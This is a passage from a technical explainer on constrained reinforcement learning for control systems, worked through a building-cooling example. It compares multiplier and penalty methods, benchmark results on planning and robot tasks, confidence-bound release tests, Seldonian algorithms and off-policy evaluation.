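where ε is the largest change in expected future violation that the new policy's next action makes in any state. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If the largest change is 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, the bound allows 14 hours above the limit. Actual violations should be far smaller, since this is a worst case, but no operator could use such a figure to show that a building will stay cool. A stricter form of the update does guarantee that every policy is feasible, provided the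 first one is. Achiam and colleagues set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical.

The version that Achiam and colleagues run on neural networks adds more approximations, so it needs precautions. The algorithm shrinks a proposed step until the estimated constraints hold. If the policy is already over its limit and no permitted step would bring it back, the algorithm updates it solely to reduce violations, regardless of reward. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by counting the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state toward the limit.

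Within each update, CPO still combines reward and violation cost into a weighted sum. It recalculates the weight at each update, whereas a multiplier method carries the old value forward. On the four-legged robot, this clearly worked better than a fixed weight. A fixed weight of 1 led to very high violation costs, and with a fixed weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

### Penalties shaped around the limit

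Other methods keep the penalty's weight fixed but build the limit into the shape of the penalty. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes two earlier methods of this kind, P3O and IPO.

P3O penalizes only the excess over the limit, max(0, J_c − d), which works much better than penalizing every minute. A is within the limit and receives no penalty, while C is penalized for 0.8 hours, so A scores higher at any weight above 1,000. Raising the weight further does no harm, because policies within the limit are never penalized. The same penalty selects the Middle controller from the earlier example at any weight above 500, although no ordinary penalty weight could select it. The team still has to know roughly how much reward overheating brings.

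IPO uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises towards infinity as the violation cost approaches the limit from below. The penalty therefore acts before a violation, although Hazra and colleagues group IPO with methods that act only after one. The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, so training has to start and stay within it, which is difficult with an untrained policy and noisy estimates.

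*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the last part of the barrier with a straight line, so that the penalty remains finite on both sides of the limit. A parameter τ sets the line's steepness. The paper bounds the duality gap by the number of constraints divided by τ, plus a term for a bonus that guides exploration near the limit. A larger τ therefore makes the approximation more accurate. But beyond the limit the penalty grows by only τ per unit of excess, so a large enough performance gain can still outweigh it. In the cooling example, τ has to be about 1,000 before A beats C.

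Hazra and colleagues' own method, IP3O, adds a small incentive for staying below the limit. The incentive fades as the policy becomes safer and turns smoothly into a penalty above the limit. They state that the method solves the constrained problem whenever the penalty factor is at least as large as the optimal multiplier. For the single dial, this seems true only when the two are equal. With a factor of 800, twice the optimal multiplier, and an incentive that fades over a scale of 0.1 hours, the best setting is about 0.044 hours. The building stays cooler than required, and the operator gives up 24 euros a day. This error is on the cautious side, which is safer than the reverse, and a second theorem in the same article bounds errors of this sort.

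### Giving the policy a remaining budget

The methods so far usually limit an average. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the limit to every run. The policy observes a safety budget, which starts at d and falls as violations occur:

z_0 = d, z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t,

where c_t is the violation cost at step t. (The full version allows for discounting, which they switched off in their experiments.) While z is zero or more, the policy earns its normal reward. Once z is negative, every step incurs a fixed charge n instead. If the building overheats for four minutes in the morning, the controller can see that it has two minutes left and run the chillers harder in the afternoon.

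In theory, the penalty n is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy under an infinite penalty has a finite expected cost, it stays within its budget with probability one, and no other policy that does so performs better. The expected cost is not finite if chance events can make a violation unavoidable, such as a power cut that leaves the building hot overnight. Training with an infinite penalty is impossible, so the algorithm uses a large finite one. Under mild conditions, including bounded costs and a bounded set of actions, the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite version as n grows.

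A finite n is again a penalty, this time for exceeding the budget, and a policy may accept a small chance of incurring it. Choosing n also takes care. On a simulated double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high violations, but raising it to 10,000 or more brought some of them back. Sootla and colleagues suspect numerical problems, since ordinary costs in that task lie between zero and one.

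Under this formula, once the budget runs out, the penalty is n per step whatever the policy does. A controller that uses up its six minutes by nine in the morning therefore has no incentive to keep the building cool for the rest of the day. Jiang and colleagues' penalty also relies on a running total, but it avoids this problem because it applies to the whole amount.

Because the budget is an input to the policy, a team can train one policy on many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained one on random budgets between 5 and 100, and its operator could tighten the limit without retraining. The method does nothing to prevent violations during training, and the researchers did not work out how to handle several constraints at once.

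### A separate multiplier for every state

A single multiplier penalizes overheating equally on a mild night and on a hot afternoon when the chilled-water store is empty. If the limit must hold in every state, each state needs its own multiplier, which a neural network can output. *Feasible Actor-Critic* used this approach in 2021, but its training oscillated.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a network makes the oscillation worse. When the algorithm raises the multiplier for one dangerous state, the network also raises it for similar states that may be safe. Later training on other states can erase a multiplier that was still needed.

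Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multipliers catch up. It also calculates a target for each state,

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and trains the network to match the targets, as one would train it to fit any table of data. F(s) is the future violation cost expected from state s, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty, which the algorithm increases up to a ceiling while violations remain large. The limit here is zero, so the policy must avoid all future violations from every starting state.

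F(s) comes from the cost critic, so a critic that underestimates danger keeps the multiplier too low. The algorithm therefore trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate. If no policy can avoid overheating from a starting state, F(s) is always positive there, so the target rises at every update and never settles.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the training settles on is feasible and optimal. The proof assumes that the network matches its targets exactly, that each policy update finds the true optimum, and that performance is concave and violation cost convex in the policy. Reinforcement learning problems generally don't meet this last assumption, which the article presents as a condition of the proof. The theorem is a good reason to try the method, but it gives little assurance about a particular trained network.

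### Keeping the multiplier running in operation

The remedy from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is to keep adjusting the multiplier, λ, while the system is in use. They train one policy that takes λ as an input, using many values of λ but not updating it during training. In operation, the controller runs for a fixed period, measures its violations, updates λ and continues. At the cooling plant, it would behave like A for ten days and like C on the eleventh.

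The long-run average then provably meets the limit with probability one. Performance comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible difference between a single measurement and the limit. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the limit by some margin and that each period's measurement is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. In a simulation with four regions to patrol, all 100 runs met their requirements over 200,000 steps.

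The published procedure starts λ at zero, so with η at 100 the plant would run C for the first twelve days and average 0.126 hours of overheating per day over its first year, which is above the limit. Lowering η to 10 improves the performance bound from 32 euros to about 3, but the plant would then run C for the first 114 days. Starting λ at 984, the top of its normal range, avoids this problem, but the operator would first have to find that figure using a simulator.

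The plant must also measure violations accurately for as long as it runs. If the thermometer fails and always shows a comfortable temperature, the controller records zero hours of violation each day and lowers λ by 10. It switches to C within eight days, even if λ starts at the top of its range, and never switches back. A fixed policy that relied on the same thermometer could also fail, but here the fault causes the controller to select the most dangerous behaviour.

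The operator has to approve a controller that changes its behaviour in service. Testing the policy at one value of the multiplier λ doesn't show how it behaves at others, so the team would have to test the policy and the multiplier update together, over periods long enough to include the switches in behaviour.

### What remains for the gate

Most of these methods still maximise a weighted sum of reward and a violation penalty, but the algorithm sets the weight. The engineer specifies a limit on hours of violation. The algorithm tracks those hours separately from the reward and sets the weight based on the difference between the hours and the limit.

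Constrained reinforcement learning algorithms return a policy even if the limit is impossible to meet, so completing training doesn't establish that the policy is acceptable. If overnight power cuts make 0.2 hours a day unavoidable, a multiplier with η at 100 rises by at least 10 at every update for as long as training continues, and training still produces a policy that someone could install. A multiplier that keeps climbing is a useful warning, but it could mean either that the limit is impossible to meet or that the algorithm has failed to find a feasible policy.

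Violations recorded during training are also a poor substitute for a test. They come from a succession of different policies, often with extra randomness for exploration, in conditions chosen for learning. Before release, the team has to fix one policy, or one policy together with its running multiplier, and estimate its violation cost on new runs. If the estimate is 0.9 hours a day, the policy fails the gate, even if the average over training was exactly 0.1.

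## Do policies trained under constraints keep their limits when tested?

Policies trained under constraints often exceed their limits when tested. On simulated robots, the better algorithms tend to finish close to the limit, some just under and some just over. On industrial planning problems, most policies in a recent comparison exceeded the limit, a few by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Industrial planning problems

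*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight constrained algorithms trained on tasks such as scheduling power stations, maintaining compressors and blending chemicals. Every task had the same limit of 25 units of violation cost, and each trained policy ran for ten test episodes. In the main results, which cover eight tasks, only 22 of the 64 pairs of algorithm and task met the limit.

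| Task | Algorithms within the limit (of 8) | Lowest violation cost | Highest violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Power grid with batteries | 6 | 0.02 | 120,440 |
| Power station scheduling | 5 | 0 | 153 |
| Compressor maintenance, random failures | 2 | 7.9 | 11,676 |
| Compressor maintenance, no random failures | 1 | 19.9 | 11,676 |
| Chemical blending | 0 | 180 | 33,597 |
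| Batch production | 0 | 71 | 84 |
| Batch production, tasks tied to equipment | 0 | 71 | 84 |

Even 22 is flattering, because on the inventory task no algorithm violated anything. On the other seven tasks, 14 pairs out of 56 passed.

The limits could be met. Ramanujam and colleagues point out that a conventional optimisation solver can find the best solution to problems like these while strictly obeying every constraint. The learning algorithms failed to find such solutions.

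Some policies both broke the limit and performed badly. On the blending task, six of the eight algorithms earned almost no reward and had violation costs of at least 180. On the inventory task, where every algorithm stayed within the limit, rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. The solver reached 11,266, and a simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock runs low earned 10,949.

TRPO-Lagrangian, a multiplier method that keeps each policy update small, was the most reliable algorithm, meeting the limit on five tasks. CPO, which applies the limit at each update, met it on four. Two of the three algorithms that learn from stored data met the limit only on the inventory task, and the third also met it on the battery grid.

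A limit of 25 doesn't mean the same thing physically in all these tasks. In the compressor task, the violation cost is the sum of penalties for badly timed maintenance, overdue maintenance and missed demand, while in the batch production tasks it is partly a count of stock levels outside their bounds. The pass counts are fair for comparing algorithms, but a plant operator can't judge from them how dangerous a cost of 26 would be.

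### Gaps between training and testing

Ramanujam and colleagues also compared each policy's test results with its results in the final epoch, or round, of training. They called a difference significant if it exceeded both 100 and 30%. Violation costs differed significantly in ten of the 64 pairs. All ten came from four algorithms: P3O, which penalises only the excess over the limit; FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO; and two versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored data.

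Violations did not always increase in testing. P3O had none when tested on the inventory task, so its violation cost in training must have been above 100. One likely reason for the higher cost in training is the extra randomness policies use to explore.

Anyone who applies a pass/fail gate would probably count more than ten gaps. The threshold for a gap is 100, which is four times the limit, so a policy whose violation cost rises by 90, from 20 in training to 110 in testing, would not count, although it goes from passing to failing badly.

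These gaps also arose under very favourable conditions. Seven of the eight tasks contain no randomness, so the test uses the same demand and prices as training. A real plant faces new weather, worn equipment and unexpected demand.

The eighth task adds random machine failures to the compressor task. When the researchers trained new policies on it, most algorithms behaved much as before, but a few crossed the limit or moved away from it. CPO's violation cost fell from 29.6 to 7.9, while that of OnCRPO, which alternates between raising reward and reducing violations, rose from 25.6 to 103. Because these policies were trained with random failures, even this task doesn't show how a policy performs under conditions absent from its training.

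The robot tasks in Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, also draw on the same range of layouts for training and testing. The obstacles move to new random positions at the start of every run, which prevents a policy from memorising a route, but the researchers did not set aside any layouts for testing.

### Simulated robots

Results on robot tasks are better, although some of the most advertised improvements start from a very poor baseline. Zhang and colleagues report that their ADRC multiplier method, which estimates and corrects for disturbances, reduces violations by up to 74%. Their main comparison covers two simulated car tasks and four learning algorithms, and measures how often policies broke the constraint during training.

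| Way of setting the multiplier | Violation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary update | 55% to 81% |
| PID controller | 45% to 73% |
| ADRC | 29% to 71% |

The largest relative improvement in this comparison cut the violation rate from 81% to 41%, which is a substantial gain for an algorithm designer, but the rate is still high for a safety limit. The smallest improvement over PID was from 73% to 71%.

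Zhang and colleagues tested finished policies on a simulated swimming robot. With PID, the violation rates were 28% and 38%, depending on the underlying algorithm. With ADRC, they were 14% and 12%.

Belouadah and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2026, with 12 algorithms on nine robot tasks. The limit was again 25 everywhere, and each algorithm trained five times on each task. Six of the algorithms did as follows:

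| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | Tasks within the limit (of 9) | Highest violation cost on any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | Multiplier with a temporary extra weight | 9 | 24.5 |
| EPO | Learned penalty | 8 | 25.2 |
| C-TRPO | Restricts each update to safe policies | 6 | 34.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Ordinary multiplier | 5 | 30.5 |
| CPPO-PID | PID multiplier | 5 | 32.7 |
| IPO | Logarithmic barrier | 1 | 34.7 |

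No violation cost here is more than 40% above the limit, which is far better than on the planning problems. CSPO, the researchers' own method, is the only one of the six that stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always perform best. On a task with a running robot, FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 and a violation cost of 20.3, while CSPO had a return of 2,008 and a violation cost of 15.5.

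However, these figures come from the last 100 epochs of training, with no separate test. The policy changes every epoch, so a violation cost of 24 is an average over many policies, some of which may be well over the limit. On a task in which a car drives to a series of goals, CSPO finished with an average of 24.0 but exceeded the limit in about 117 of 500 epochs, compared with 141 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO also recovered faster, in about four epochs instead of seven. On another task, in which a simpler robot presses buttons, CSPO exceeded the limit in 104 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 83.

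A team that kept the policy from the final epoch could therefore have one that breaks the limit, even if it used the best algorithm in the table.

### What earlier benchmarks found

The early results on Safety Gym surprised Ray and colleagues, one of whom had introduced CPO two years before. They compared CPO with two multiplier methods on 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. They measured violation as the excess over the limit, divided by the excess of PPO, a standard algorithm trained with no constraint.

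| Algorithm | Return, relative to PPO | Excess violation, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess, although it is the method designed to respect the limit at every step. The multiplier methods removed nearly all of it but reduced the return by between two thirds and three quarters. On the planning problems, however, CPO stayed within the limit on more tasks than any other method except TRPO-Lagrangian. An algorithm's record on one set of tasks therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether it will keep a limit on another.

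In 2022, Sootla and colleagues looked at individual runs when comparing their remaining-budget method with CPO and multiplier methods. They trained each method five times and tested the policies on 100 runs. In a task where a robot balances a double pendulum with a budget of 40, the CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian policies met the limit on average, but their violation totals varied widely between runs. These policies had learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. A few runs were about as bad as those of a policy trained with no constraint.

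The choice of limit can also make a constraint look more effective than it is. In their Safety Gym tests, Sootla and colleagues set the budget equal to the average violation cost of an unconstrained policy, so meeting a constraint on the average required very little improvement. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian lowered the average, but many individual runs still went far over the budget. The remaining-budget method kept all but a few runs within it, though in some runs the robot achieved little because it prioritized safety.

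Constraining the worst 1% of runs still left a significant number over the budget. PID control of the multiplier made training steadier, but the finished policies were about as safe as those from the ordinary multiplier.

### Why policies miss their limits

Researchers most often blame limit violations in testing on the oscillation that arises when the multiplier lags behind the policy. Zhang and colleagues and Belouadah and colleagues each designed a method to reduce this lag, and both groups report steadier training.

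Methods like CPO predict the effect of each update from a simplified model of the policy, and Belouadah and colleagues note that these methods are sensitive to errors in that approximation. An error of a few percent makes little difference to reward, but it can push a policy over a strict limit.

Algorithms such as SAC get more use out of each simulated run by learning from stored data on actions that earlier versions of the policy took. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the resulting cost estimates may not match what the current policy does. This could explain why these algorithms did so badly on the compressor tasks, with violation costs between 8,600 and 11,676. FOCOPS and CPO use fresh data, and the researchers attribute any gaps between their training and testing results mainly to cautious updates that limit reward. That explanation fits CPO better than FOCOPS, which had large gaps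 in violation cost on three tasks and scored 616 and 962 on the two compressor tasks.

The same problem is worse for a policy learned entirely from recorded data, because it cannot test actions during training. Suppose the cooling team has five years of logs from the old controller, which never drained the chilled-water store on a hot morning. The logs then contain no example of the overheating that follows. The cost critic has to extrapolate, and if its estimate is too low, draining the store appears to save money without causing overheating. Training searches for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to find the actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The usual remedies are to keep the policy close to the recorded actions or to treat unfamiliar actions as dangerous. Both give up some possible savings, and neither can reveal a hazard that the logs never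 recorded.

The planning tasks are also hard because a small change to an action can make the whole plan infeasible, a problem that has little to do with the choice of algorithm. In a factory schedule, for example, a small change to one batch can leave a machine occupied when the next job needs it, whereas small changes to a simulated robot's actions usually have small effects. Ramanujam and colleagues argue that these abrupt changes in feasibility make the updates unstable, and that delays between an action and the violation it causes make it harder to learn which action was responsible. Many real plants have decisions of this kind, such as whether to switch a compressor on or off, so success with robots may not carry over to them.

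### How reporting affects the conclusion

Training the same algorithm twice, from different random starting points, can produce one safe policy and one unsafe policy. Papers usually average the results of several runs, which can hide an unsafe policy.

Suppose the cooling team trains five policies. Four overheat the building for 0.05 hours a day, and the fifth for 0.3. The average is 0.1 hours, so the algorithm appears to meet the 0.1-hour limit even though one policy exceeds it by a factor of three. If the fifth policy overheats the building for 0.9 hours, the average rises to 0.22, which is above the limit. But Belouadah and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarter of the results. That mean stays at about 0.05 hours however bad the fifth policy is.

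The interquartile mean is reasonable for comparing typical performance, since one outlier can distort an ordinary average of five runs. But it is a bad way to judge safety, because the outlier may be the policy that someone installs. Stating how many of the five policies met the limit would be more useful.

Ray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only the excess over the limit in each run, so a cautious run cannot cancel out an unsafe one. Their average still doesn't show how the excess is distributed across runs. PPO-Lagrangian's score of 0.026, averaged over 54 training runs, could mean that many runs went slightly over the limit, or that 53 stayed within it and one exceeded it by 40% more than a policy with no constraint.

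Differences between runs can be large. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, TRPO with an ordinary multiplier has a violation rate of 64% on the race-car task, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Another table in the paper, which covers different settings and gives no spread, lists 87% for the same algorithm and task. The ADRC version of PPO has a rate of 47% in the first table and 33% in the second. The new method therefore looks much better in the second table than in the first.

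Another convention is to rank algorithms by return only if they meet the limit, as Belouadah and colleagues do when they highlight the best result on each task. This can change which algorithm ranks first. On a task in which a car presses buttons, IPO had a higher return than CSPO (1.13 versus 0.70), but its violation cost of 34.7 exceeded the limit, so CSPO ranks first.

The rule is right in principle, but near the limit, noise can decide whether an algorithm qualifies. One algorithm qualifies on the car-and-goals task with a violation cost of 24.97 ± 0.8, while PPO-Lagrangian is disqualified on a humanoid robot task at 25.49 ± 0.7. Another five training runs might well have reversed both results.

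Ramanujam and colleagues use a third convention, which again combines reward and violations into a penalised score. They rescale reward and violation cost to run from 0 to 1 on each task, combine them using 101 different weights, and choose the algorithm that scores best at the most weights. They use many weights to avoid relying on any single one, and they warn that the rescaling can shrink large differences in violations.

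On the compressor task without random failures, the two versions of SAC rank first even though their violation cost is 11,461, more than 450 times the limit. The reward on this task counts only the cost of electricity and of gas bought from outside, so a policy can save a great deal by leaving customers without gas, and these two had some of the worst records for unmet demand. In scores recalculated from the published averages, they come first at about 40 of the 101 weights, the ones that emphasize reward most. TRPO-Lagrangian comes first at 36 and FOCOPS at 25. A gate that rejected any policy with a violation cost above the limit of 25 would have chosen TRPO-Lagrangian, the only one of the eight algorithms that met it.

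## How is a violation rate estimated, and when does a policy pass?

A short test can make an unsafe policy look safe, so the gate should compare the limit with an upper confidence bound rather than the measured average. This bound is the highest violation rate that is reasonably plausible given the test results.

Suppose the cooling plant's operator allows overheating on at most 1% of days. The team runs a new policy for 90 days, and the building never overheats. The measured rate is zero, so a test that only compares this rate with the limit would pass the policy. But a policy that overheats the building on 2% of days, twice the limit, has a 16% chance (0.98^90) of going 90 days without overheating.

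### The upper confidence bound

With no violations in n days, the 95% upper bound is the rate p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For 90 days, p is about 3.3%. At any higher rate, the chance of 90 clean days would be less than 5%. The bound is more than three times the limit, so the policy does not pass yet.

The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, which also gives 3.3% here. Winkler, Smith and Fryback call it very accurate for large n in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The same problem arises in medicine when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges surgeons to calculate this bound before they assume the technique is safe.

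If the test contains violations, the upper bound is the violation rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. In a worked example from NIST, the American standards agency, 4 of 20 items are defective, a measured rate of 20%. The upper end of the 90% interval, which is also the one-sided 95% bound, is 40%.

The 95% confidence level means that the upper bound is at or above the true violation rate in at least 95% of tests, whatever that rate is (Scholz, 2007). Passing doesn't give a policy a 95% chance of being feasible, because that chance also depends on which policies the team tests. If a team tests only infeasible policies, every policy it releases is infeasible.

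### How long the test has to be

To bring the bound down to 1%, the team needs 299 clean days. If one day has a violation, it needs 473 days in total, and if two do, it needs 628. Each of these tests gives a policy at exactly 1% a chance of just under 5% of passing. Better policies have the following chances:

| True share of days with a violation | 299 days, none violating | 473 days, at most one | 628 days, at most two |
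|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% (the limit) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A policy with a true violation rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, passes the 299-day test only about 55% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy would need to overheat the building on no more than about one day in 5,800.

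The team has to choose one column before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 299 days, sees one violation and then extends the test to 473 days. A policy at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The increase is small after one extension but grows if the team extends the test after every failure.

### When days are not independent

These figures are valid only if each day is a separate trial and the test days resemble the days on which the policy will run. Weather breaks the first assumption because conditions persist from one day to the next. Suppose hot spells last three days, and a policy either copes with a whole spell or overheats the building on every day of it. If the test consists of such spells, 299 days contain only about 100 separate trials, and the upper bound after a test with no violations is about 3%. A clogged filter or a drifting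 thermometer can link the results of different days over much longer periods.

The second assumption fails if the team tests in winter and runs the policy in July.

A simulator can test a policy quickly, and drawing new weather, demand and faults for each day makes the days independent. But the resulting bound on the violation rate applies only to simulated days. If the simulated compressor never breaks, even a million days without a violation provide no evidence about how the policy handles a compressor failure.

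### Choosing among many candidates

An error rate of 5% per test is too high for a team that tests many policies. Suppose 20 candidates all sit at the limit, or a hair above it, so that none should pass. If each faces its own 5% test on separate days, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

The same thing happens if the team trains and tests one policy at a time until one passes. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem that arises without a formal test. Estimating every candidate's risk and picking the most aggressive one that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk estimates are too low.

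One remedy is to divide the 5% among the 20 candidates. Each is then tested at 0.25%, which takes 597 clean days, or nearly 12,000 days for all of them. Choosing a single candidate using other data and testing only that one, on 299 fresh days, usually requires less data.

A team that expects to need several attempts can still divide the 5% in advance, halving the share each time: 2.5% for the first attempt (368 clean days), 1.25% for the second (437), and so on. The total chance of wrongly releasing a policy then never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the team makes.

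Several constraints on one policy need no such correction. Suppose the plant has limits on heat, humidity and three other quantities, and a policy must pass a 5% test on each. If the policy is infeasible, it breaks at least one limit, say humidity. To be released, it has to pass all five tests, including the one for humidity, so

P(passes all five) ≤ P(passes the humidity test) ≤ 5%.

Adding constraints can only lower the chance of a wrongful release, because failing any one of them stops the policy. Each extra candidate policy, however, is another that could pass by luck.

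Requiring a policy to pass a separate test for each constraint makes good policies fail more often. A policy that breaks each of the five constraints on 0.2% of days, independently, has only a 5% chance of passing all five 299-day tests.

### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built these ideas into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The algorithm must satisfy

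Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g is positive if the policy behaves unacceptably. For the cooling plant, g could be the true share of violating days minus 1%. The only randomness is in the data, so δ is the largest acceptable chance that unlucky data lead the algorithm to return an infeasible policy.

Their usual design works as follows:

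1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that should perform well and is also likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for each constraint.
4. Return the candidate if every bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Step 2 accounts for the length of the test. If the second part of the data covers 299 days, a candidate with a predicted rate of 0.9% would almost certainly fail, so the algorithm looks for a safer candidate even if it saves less money.

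The search for a candidate can use a penalty. In one experiment, Thomas and his co-authors predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. They wanted the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points. A regression with a penalty weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, almost as large as with no penalty. The Seldonian version with the same weight had a gap of 0.03. A badly chosen weight did little harm once the algorithm also had to pass a separate test.

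The confidence bound in step 3 matters a great deal when the limit applies to a quantity such as hours. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the hours are distributed, except that no day can have more than 24. Its 95% upper bound is

average + 24 × √(ln 20 / 2n).

With a limit of 0.1 hours, even a policy that never overheats the building needs about 86,000 days of testing to pass. That may be practical in a fast simulator, but it would take 236 years in real operation.

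The alternative is Student's t-test, which estimates the spread from the data and assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed. Thomas and his co-authors call an algorithm that relies on such a convenient but false assumption "quasi-Seldonian". In a synthetic hiring example, the strict version needed around 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the quasi-Seldonian version needed about 10,000. Both kept error rates below the permitted 5%.

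The t-test can pass a policy that exceeds the limit if its violations are rare but long. Suppose a policy overheats the building for 20 hours on one day in 100, which averages 0.2 hours per day, or twice the limit. It has a 40% chance of going 90 days without a violation. The measured mean and spread would then both be zero, so the t-test's upper bound would also be zero and the policy would pass. A team facing this risk should also limit the share of days with violations. The exact bound on that share requires no assumption about severity.

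### The insulin experiment

Thomas and his co-authors tested the algorithm on a control policy that sets insulin doses for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a formula calculates the dose from the patient's blood sugar and the size of the meal, using two personal settings. A doctor chooses a plausible range for each setting, and each day the patient uses a random pair from those ranges. After some days, the algorithm may recommend narrower ranges.

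The constraint was that the change must not increase low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death. The score used to measure low blood sugar gave extra weight to severe episodes, and δ was set to 5%.

This algorithm tested a fixed list of 27 candidate pairs of ranges, all on the same days, without splitting the data. It therefore divided the 5% by 28 (one share for each candidate and one for the doctor's original ranges). It returned the passing candidate with the best predicted performance. The comparison algorithm was the same but had no constraint, although its objective did penalise low blood sugar.

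In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common. The comparison algorithm often did, especially with few days of data. The comparison algorithm needed about 75 days of data to be safe at least 95% of the time, and by then the Seldonian algorithm was also returning solutions frequently. The test therefore delayed improvement very little in this case.

They also tested other constraints, with 32 trials each. When the constraint counted only the minutes below a fixed blood-sugar threshold, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most days contributed little or nothing to the measure. When the constraint ruled out any increase in time with high blood sugar, the algorithm returned no solution in any trial. This was correct, because the researchers checked all 27 candidates and found that each would either have broken the constraint or performed worse than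 the original ranges.

The results come from a simulator, mainly from one simulated patient. The algorithm used t-tests, so its 5% guarantee is approximate. It also used a second, inaccurate model of the patient to reduce noise in its estimates. Without that model, the algorithm did sometimes cause more low blood sugar, but in well under 5% of trials.

### Estimating violations from old data

The insulin experiment used off-policy evaluation, which uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how a new policy would behave. The algorithm evaluated settings that nobody had yet used on their own. This method is attractive for a cooling plant, where running an untested policy for 299 days could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

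Importance weighting counts each recorded outcome more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the recorded action. For a single decision, with old policy μ and new policy π,

expected violation cost under π = average under μ of [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] × c(s, a).

Suppose the old controller drains the chilled-water store on a random 1% of hot mornings, and the new policy would do so on 50%. Draining always causes overheating, and nothing else does. Each recorded morning with draining has a weight of 50. On average, a log of 200 hot mornings contains two with draining, which gives the correct estimate of 2 × 50/200 = 50%. But one such morning gives an estimate of 25%, and six give 150%. There is a 13% chance that the log contains none, which gives an estimate of zero.

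The method is correct on average, but when violations are rare, its estimate depends on a handful of days. A confidence bound reflects this, but weights of up to 50 make the range of possible values 50 times as wide, so Hoeffding's inequality needs 2,500 times as many days to give an equally tight bound.

Long sequences of decisions are worse because the weights for each decision multiply. A controller that acts every six minutes makes 240 decisions a day. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, that day gets a weight of 1.05^240, or about 120,000. Thomas and his co-authors avoided this by choosing the insulin settings at random once a day, which leaves one weight per day.

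The old policy must also have taken every action the new one might take. Many real controllers always respond to the same conditions in the same way, so their logs have no random variation to reweight. As Thomas and his co-authors point out, if the patient had used the same two settings every day, the algorithm could not have evaluated any others.

The main alternative is to fit a cost critic to the log. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced a simple way to do this, called fitted Q evaluation. It starts with an arbitrary critic Q_0 and repeats two steps. First, it computes a target for every recorded step:

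y = c + γQ_{k−1}(s′, π(s′)).

Each training target is the recorded violation cost plus the discounted future cost that the current critic predicts if the new policy takes over from the next state, s′. The method then fits a new critic, Q_k, to these targets by ordinary regression. Each round extends the prediction one step further into the future. After enough rounds, the critic's average prediction over the starting states is the estimate of the policy's violation cost.

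No weights multiply, so the estimates are much steadier. They can be biased, however, and Le and his co-authors bound the error by roughly

√γ/(1 − γ)^1.5 × √β × (fitting error),

where β measures how badly the log covers the situations that policies could lead to. With γ at 0.99, the first factor is about 1,000, so this is an explanation of what can go wrong rather than a figure for a release decision. They also mention a case, the "combination lock", in which only one exact sequence of actions leads to the outcome. There β can grow without limit, and the method needs exponentially many samples. A violation that follows only from an unusual series of actions is a similar problem.

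On a grid with holes in the ice, where falling into a hole costs 1, their algorithm learned a policy that stayed within a violation cost limit of 0.1. It learned from 5,000 recorded runs of a policy whose violation cost was about 0.13. In a car-racing game, the algorithm met limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre, and fitted Q evaluation estimated violation costs far more accurately than methods based on importance weighting.

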